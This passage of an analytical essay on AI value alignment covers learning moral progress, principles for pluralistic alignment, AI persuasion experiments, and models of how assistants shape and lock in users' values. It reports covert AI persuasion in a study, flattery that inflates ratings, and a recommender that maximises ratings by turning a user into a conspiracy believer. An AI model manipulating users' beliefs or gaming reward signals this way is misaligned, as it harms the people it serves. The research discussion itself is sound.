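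A machine learning human values in the past couldn't have safely assumed that later values are better. Slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe before Europeans built plantation societies in the Americas, so a machine with that rule would have classed the plantations as progress. The rule would also have failed after the American Civil War, when southern states took back many of the rights that freed people had just gained.

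The origins of the two positions wouldn't have helped much either. Abolitionism spread through Quaker meetings and evangelical churches, so it was as much a product of society as slaveholding was. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic decline did much to end slavery in the British Caribbean. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Britain banned the trade. If Williams was right, the public's change of mind is weaker evidence that slavery was wrong, but abolition was just as good.

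A learner could have done better by looking at the people whom slavery affected most. Its defenders often said that slaves were content or unfit for freedom, but escapes, revolts and the memoirs of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano contradicted them. Many people risked their lives to escape slavery and hardly anyone who escaped tried to return, while nothing comparable happened with wigs. Much of this evidence was available in 1700, but a machine that observed only merchants and politicians would have missed it. Tallying slaves' stated views would not have been enough, since some may have adapted to their situation, as Vasanti did, or been afraid to complain.

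So a learner could have found strong evidence against slavery if it had given slaves' interests the same weight as their owners'. As with the herders, most of the people around it would not have taught it to do this. A relativist can add that equal weight is our own standard, and that a slaveholder would have seen abolition as decline. Data about what people want and do can't settle that disagreement, so designers who want a machine to recognise changes like abolition as progress have to decide that everyone's interests count equally.

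### Principles that different people could accept

Gabriel looks for a fair way to make such decisions. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to convince everyone with evidence and reason. If she built it into powerful machines anyway, she would be imposing her values on other people. He therefore seeks principles that people with different values could accept, and discusses three ways to find them.

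One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights against violence have wide support but offer little guidance about what a machine should aim for, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but are less widely supported. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented among the documents.

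Another way to choose principles is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose without knowing their own place in society or their moral beliefs, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. They would also have reason to reject wife-beating and slavery, since any of them might turn out to be the wife or the slave. The third way is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure. Gabriel notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few mild conditions all at once.

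The most serious objection is that these methods either depend on who takes part or assume much of what they are supposed to establish. An overlapping consensus among European governments in 1750 would have permitted the slave trade. The veil of ignorance rules it out, but only because Rawls and Gabriel start from the conviction that people are free and equal. A slaveholder who rejects that conviction has no reason to go behind the veil. Gabriel could defend the premise well by replying that any procedure has to start somewhere, and that this starting point at least doesn't favour one religion or way of life.

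### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that aligning AI with people's combined preferences is the wrong goal, because those preferences help keep bad institutions going. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, and estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. A machine that adapted to such practices would make them easier to continue.

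One proposal is that a machine should aim to solve the user's problem within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, it should adapt to surface conventions such as language, date formats and dietary habits, and respect legitimate disagreements, such as how far adult children should look after their parents. It should not go along with values that violate the limits, even if most local people hold them.

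Kazeev and Phan treat the limits as constraints, so a machine may not lie even when lying would do more good. If a government requires a machine to leave something out, they say it should omit as little as the law allows and disclose the restriction where it can. If a government requires the machine to state a falsehood, no response meets their standard, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

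Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of the floor comes from a particular tradition, but they reply that each part has a test other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the machine itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of cultural bias, but it exposes a bigger problem. Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no such outside test. By their own criterion, a husband's authority over his wife could then count as a matter of legitimate disagreement, although they clearly want to rule out support for domestic violence. In a country where wife-beating was legal, a machine could give a husband accurate, honest and lawful advice on making his wife obey him, and by the same standards it could have kept the accounts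 of a slave plantation in eighteenth-century Jamaica.

They can reply that beatings cause measurable harm and that they would keep separate safety rules against harmful but lawful requests. But measured harm matters to the machine only if it cares about the person harmed, and none of the four parts of the floor requires that. The floor would still have helped Vasanti, because an accurate and competent assistant could have told her that the law was on her side and that a women's union nearby made loans. That would have given her a real choice without telling her what to value.

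Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would leave more to the people concerned. They want AI to support human flourishing, with users and communities deciding what that means for them. One person might authorise a machine to hold her to her long-term goals, and another might choose one that simply follows instructions. They reject both paternalism and the idea that a machine should satisfy any preference. Their proposal respects the Pirzadi women, who can say what they want and why. It works less well when a person has adapted to mistreatment or when some members of a community speak for the rest. While Vasanti stayed with her husband, he would probably have chosen the goals for an assistant in their home, and she might well have agreed to them.

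## What happens when AI becomes part of the society that forms values?

An assistant that talked to Vasanti every day at home would have helped shape what she accepted. Suppose it had inferred from her behaviour that she put up with the beatings, and so helped her avoid annoying her husband. Her life would have become slightly easier to bear, giving her less reason to leave, and her later behaviour would have seemed to confirm the assistant's inference.

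If people get their values partly from those they talk to, and they now talk to AI, then an AI that learns human values also helps to shape them, although value learning usually treats those values as independent of the learner. How much this matters depends on how strongly AI can influence people, and on whether it does so in ordinary use.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. People first rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

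All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
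|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims changed minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. But the slower AI wrote less of everything, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the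 difference.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too little to distinguish from zero. In a new decision about donating, made four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

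A value holds across many situations, so a change of opinion about one policy is weak evidence of a change in values, especially when most of the change disappears within a year. By contrast, German children who were offered a year of regular afternoons with a mentor they could get to know kept most of their gain in prosociality for two years afterward. AI may therefore be more likely to change people's values through long companionship than by winning arguments, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test companionship.

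### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

People rarely use a chatbot that openly tries to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

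The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it. But the estimated effect on the users it did reach was also small, at 0.068 standard deviations. Its remarks were short, and users who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded.

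Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people gave their opinions immediately afterwards but might have read the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among users who had talked about a relevant subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. If persuasion fades as quickly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, most of the 21 points would also disappear within a year.

Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The experiment is reassuring about secret campaigns on a single policy but less informative about values, because an assistant can have the same slant on many subjects for years without anyone intending it. For example, an assistant that always favoured individual choice over family duty would have chances to express that preference in far more than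 3.4% of conversations.

Both experiments tested adults, but people acquire many of their norms before adulthood. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. At about that age, children in the eight-society study were starting to follow local norms that required them to give something up.

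People's use of AI does not show that it influences them. A teenager may ask a chatbot how to apologise to a friend and ignore the answer, or get the same answer her mother would have given. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to turn to it. A better test would copy the mentoring experiment by offering an assistant to a random half of the families who wanted one, then measuring how the children shared and whom they trusted two years later.

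### An assistant that remembers who you were

An assistant could also affect values without trying to persuade anyone, just by treating people as the people they used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this. V is what a person values, M is her assistant's picture of what she values, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in present circumstances. In each period,

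change in V = a × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = r × (V − M)

The assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength a, and experience pulls her towards E with strength w. The assistant updates its picture at rate r. The full model also includes a pull towards neighbours' values, which is zero in a uniform group because everyone has the same values.

Suppose that circumstances change steadily at speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. For M to move at speed v, r × (V − M) must equal v, so the assistant's picture trails the person by v / r. Putting this into the first equation gives

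v = −a × (v / r) + w × (E − V)

and therefore

E − V = (v / w) × (1 + a / r)

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same result, writing α for a and λ for r. If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, a person without an assistant lags 0.1 behind her circumstances. With an assistant for which a is 0.2 and r is 0.1, she lags 0.3 behind them.

The distance between the person's values and the assistant's estimate of them, v / r, does not depend on a. In this example it is 0.1 whether the assistant has tripled her lag or has no influence on her. Checking how accurately a learner describes someone's values therefore can't show how much the learner has shaped them.

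The assistant also slows recovery from a sudden change. With the same numbers, a person without an assistant closes 90% of the gap in about 23 periods, while a person with one needs about 77. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, meaning that values freeze at an earlier state, and they describe a simulated population with a strong assistant as trapped. But that simulation ran for only 150 periods, and at the paper's default settings the equations imply that half of the remaining gap would close about every 90 periods. The lock-in is permanent only if the assistant never updates its picture, which means r is zero. In that case, after a single shift in circumstances, a person with these values of a and w makes only a third of the adjustment, no matter how much time passes.

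People also change their circumstances, for instance by voting for new laws. Tomašev and colleagues represent this by letting people's average values pull E towards them with strength k. Everything then moves at a speed of

v / (1 + (k / w) × (1 + a / r))

If k is 0.1, society changes at half its original speed without assistants and at a quarter of it with them. The lag between people and their circumstances is now only 0.075 with assistants, because circumstances have slowed down too. A small lag could therefore hide a large effect on the whole society.

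These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a* for a personal assistant. The covert chatbot gives a rough estimate of about 0.034 per eight weeks, assuming it argued for a position one standard deviation from the user's own. An assistant that largely updated its picture of the user over the same eight weeks (*r* = 1) would lengthen her lag by 3.4%, far less than tripling it. An assistant that people consult about everything could have a stronger pull.

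The tripling also requires circumstances to keep moving in one direction. In most of the simulations they wander at random, and there the same assistant would increase the typical gap by about 58%. The model also leaves out any help the assistant gives in understanding what has changed. If that help tripled w, the lag would return to 0.1.

### When circumstances reward the wrong values

People in the model do better the closer their values are to E, so circumstances determine which values are best. While Vasanti depended on her husband, accepting the beatings may well have been the attitude that caused her the least trouble. In the model, her resignation would count as a successful adjustment, and an assistant that remembered her earlier hopes would be an obstacle to it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of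 human rights protections, and that loyalty to earlier values might sometimes protect people.

The formula still holds despite this objection if E means only the values that circumstances encourage. In that case, a long lag is not necessarily bad, and someone has to decide separately which changes count as progress.

The same problem affects the remedy that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, an assistant that supports a user's values less when they no longer fit her circumstances. To such an assistant, the values of an English opponent of the slave trade in 1700 would have seemed outdated. It would have stopped supporting his convictions just when the people around him were pressing him to give them up.

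### Which Bob should the machine serve?

Suppose designers drop E and ask the machine to serve the person herself. If the machine can change her, they still have to say which version of her it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob. A recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first he rates being shown one at −100, but once he believes, he rates it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him n theories in a row earns

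−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

A system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob, because leaving him alone earns it nothing. It can do this even while judging correctly what he wants at each moment.

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that the reward function can change and the machine's actions can affect it. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They then compare eight goals designers might choose.

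| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to turn her into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The machine can ignore everything she wanted before |
| The person's at the start | The machine may keep her as she was, or make her later self miserable |
| That of the person she would have become without AI | The machine can't help her do better than that, and may still change her in unwanted ways |
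| The person's at each moment, provided AI doesn't alter how she develops | The machine may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | The machine still learns to use clickbait |
| That of one version the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| That of every version she could become | The machine may have to do nothing |

Existing systems come close to some of these. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery can raise the rating. A machine that first learns what someone wants and then pursues it for a long time resembles the third. Such a machine can do harm even when it has learned correctly what the person wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit,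 a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A machine that kept pursuing his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

The last goal permits an action only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI. This is much like acting only where all of someone's idealised selves agree, and it is just as cautious. Bob's views on conspiracy theories differ before and after his conversion, so the machine may not show him any. But the same numbers could describe a child who dislikes her first piano lesson and loves the later ones, so the rule would also forbid piano lessons, which makes it a poor rule.

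Carroll and colleagues define a machine's influence on a person by comparing how she develops with how she would have developed if the machine had done nothing. Researchers can estimate that difference while some people don't use AI. Once nearly everyone uses it, even a person who avoids it has friends and teachers who use it, so nobody can observe how she would have turned out in a society without it.

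### Rules about how people change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern how it does so. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values, and propose five limits on a machine that tries to make someone's life go well:

- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
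- The person should approve of how things went when she looks back.
- It should change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with some baseline.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit would not protect Bob, because he would approve of his conversion afterward. The fourth probably would, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, but it would not rule out Carlsmith's novel, which turns altruists into egoists without any falsehoods. The third might, if the designers set it low enough.

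The third limit can miss some of the machine's influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's average expected preferences with and without that influence. Clara, for example, ends up near +0.8 or −0.8 depending on which speaker she hears first. Suppose she would have stayed at 0 without an assistant, and the assistant tosses a coin to choose her first speaker. Her expected position is still 0, so the measure records no influence, even though the assistant's choice determines which position she ends up near. The definition used by Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares all the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

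Limiting AI's influence on each person also doesn't limit its effect on a society. Moving every voter by one point in the same direction would be a tiny change for each voter but could decide a close election.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the size of each limit. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Under that baseline, the influence of Vasanti's husband would have counted as natural and the assistant's as interference.

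People also have preferences about how their own preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) emphasise this in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and distinguish ordinary changes of preference from permissible ones and from manipulation. Bob might be happy for a friend to talk him into a new belief but not for a company to do it to keep him watching. A machine could ask him whether he minds before it starts to influence him, while he is still undecided.

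### Freezing, following or protecting

Designers could have a machine freeze people's values, follow them as they change, or protect the process by which they change. Freezing values gives some protection against manipulation and against a society that is getting worse, but it also preserves today's mistakes. A developer's written principles can have a similar effect if nobody revises them, and they pull every user towards the same values.

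Following means updating quickly. If r rises from 0.1 to 1 in the lag example, the lag falls from 0.3 to 0.12, close to what it would be without an assistant. But a machine that counts as successful whenever it satisfies current values can also succeed by changing those values, as it does with Bob. It will also follow changes that other people cause, so if Vasanti's husband wore her down, the assistant would update its estimate of her values to match.

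The third option is to let values change but restrict how AI takes part. Rules could require a machine to disclose any position it is arguing for, keep its claims accurate, point people to others who disagree, and show users what they used to want if they ask. Researchers can test such rules. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that limiting an AI to short, slow messages removes its advantage over expert debaters, though it can still persuade people. Since their participants were bad at noticing false claims, developers or outside auditors would have to check accuracy.

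I think protecting the process is the best of the three, because designers don't have to know in advance which values people should end up with. They still have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, so the approach isn't neutral. An assistant that followed these rules would not have secretly steered Vasanti towards leaving, but her husband would probably have seen even accurate information about the law as interference.
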